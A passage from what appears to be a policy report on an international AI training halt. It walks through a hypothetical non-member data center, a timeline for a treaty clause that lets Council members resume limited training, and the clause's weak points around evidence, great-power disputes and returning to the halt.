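Suppose a non-member begins a gigawatt-scale data center on 1 January and plans to finish it in a year. The finished site could run about 770,000 H100s at the power use Scher and Thiergart give for them. The first hall opens in August with 50,000. The United States reports the site, and no other member supplied it.

| Date | Event | What Council members may do |
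|---|---|---|
| 15 February | The non-member has refused monitoring, and the United States reports the site | Keep to the normal limits |
| 1 March | The Technical Body confirms that the site could hold more than 10,000 chips | Prepare staff, code and data |
| 1 August | The first 50,000 chips start running, and the United States reports them | Continue preparing |
| 15 August | The Technical Body confirms the chips from shipping records and a whistleblower | Continue preparing |
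| 22 August | The Council has not rejected the finding | Train up to 9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 2 September | A member using 100,000 H100s completes its run | Use the new model under inspection |
| 15 October | The non-member accepts monitoring, and inspectors confirm it | Return to the 10^24 FLOP ceiling |

In this version the clause works well. The non-member could have trained alone for three weeks before members were free to respond, and members that had prepared matched its largest possible run in less than two more weeks. The cap was 90 times the normal ceiling but less than a tenth of the computation that GPT-6 Astra probably used. Permission ended early because the non-member accepted inspectors.

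The first weak point is the evidence. If members needed two more months to confirm the chips, the site could have performed about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP before they were free to train. A member with 100,000 H100s would then need about six weeks to catch up. Members could also resume training by mistake. If the non-member had used its chips only to serve customers, as it claimed, members would have trained several powerful new models in response to a training run that never happened.

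China could not block the finding alone, because with the United States excluded from the vote, five of the other six Council members would have to reject it. But China could still call the finding invalid, as Russia did with snapback, and treat an American training run as a breach. If China then suspended its own limits, a dispute about a non-member would become a race between the two leading countries.

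The return to the halt could also fail. Once American and Chinese companies had new models, their governments might prefer another period of training to an inspection that would end the training. They could make unreasonable demands of the non-member so that it kept refusing monitoring. The Technical Body would have to notice this and decline to renew the permission to train.

If the non-member kept the site running and opened the rest on 1 January, it could pass 10^27 FLOP within a week. The clause would then not permit a larger response, no matter how many times the Technical Body renewed it. Members would have to stop the project by sanctions or force, let it continue, or abandon the halt.
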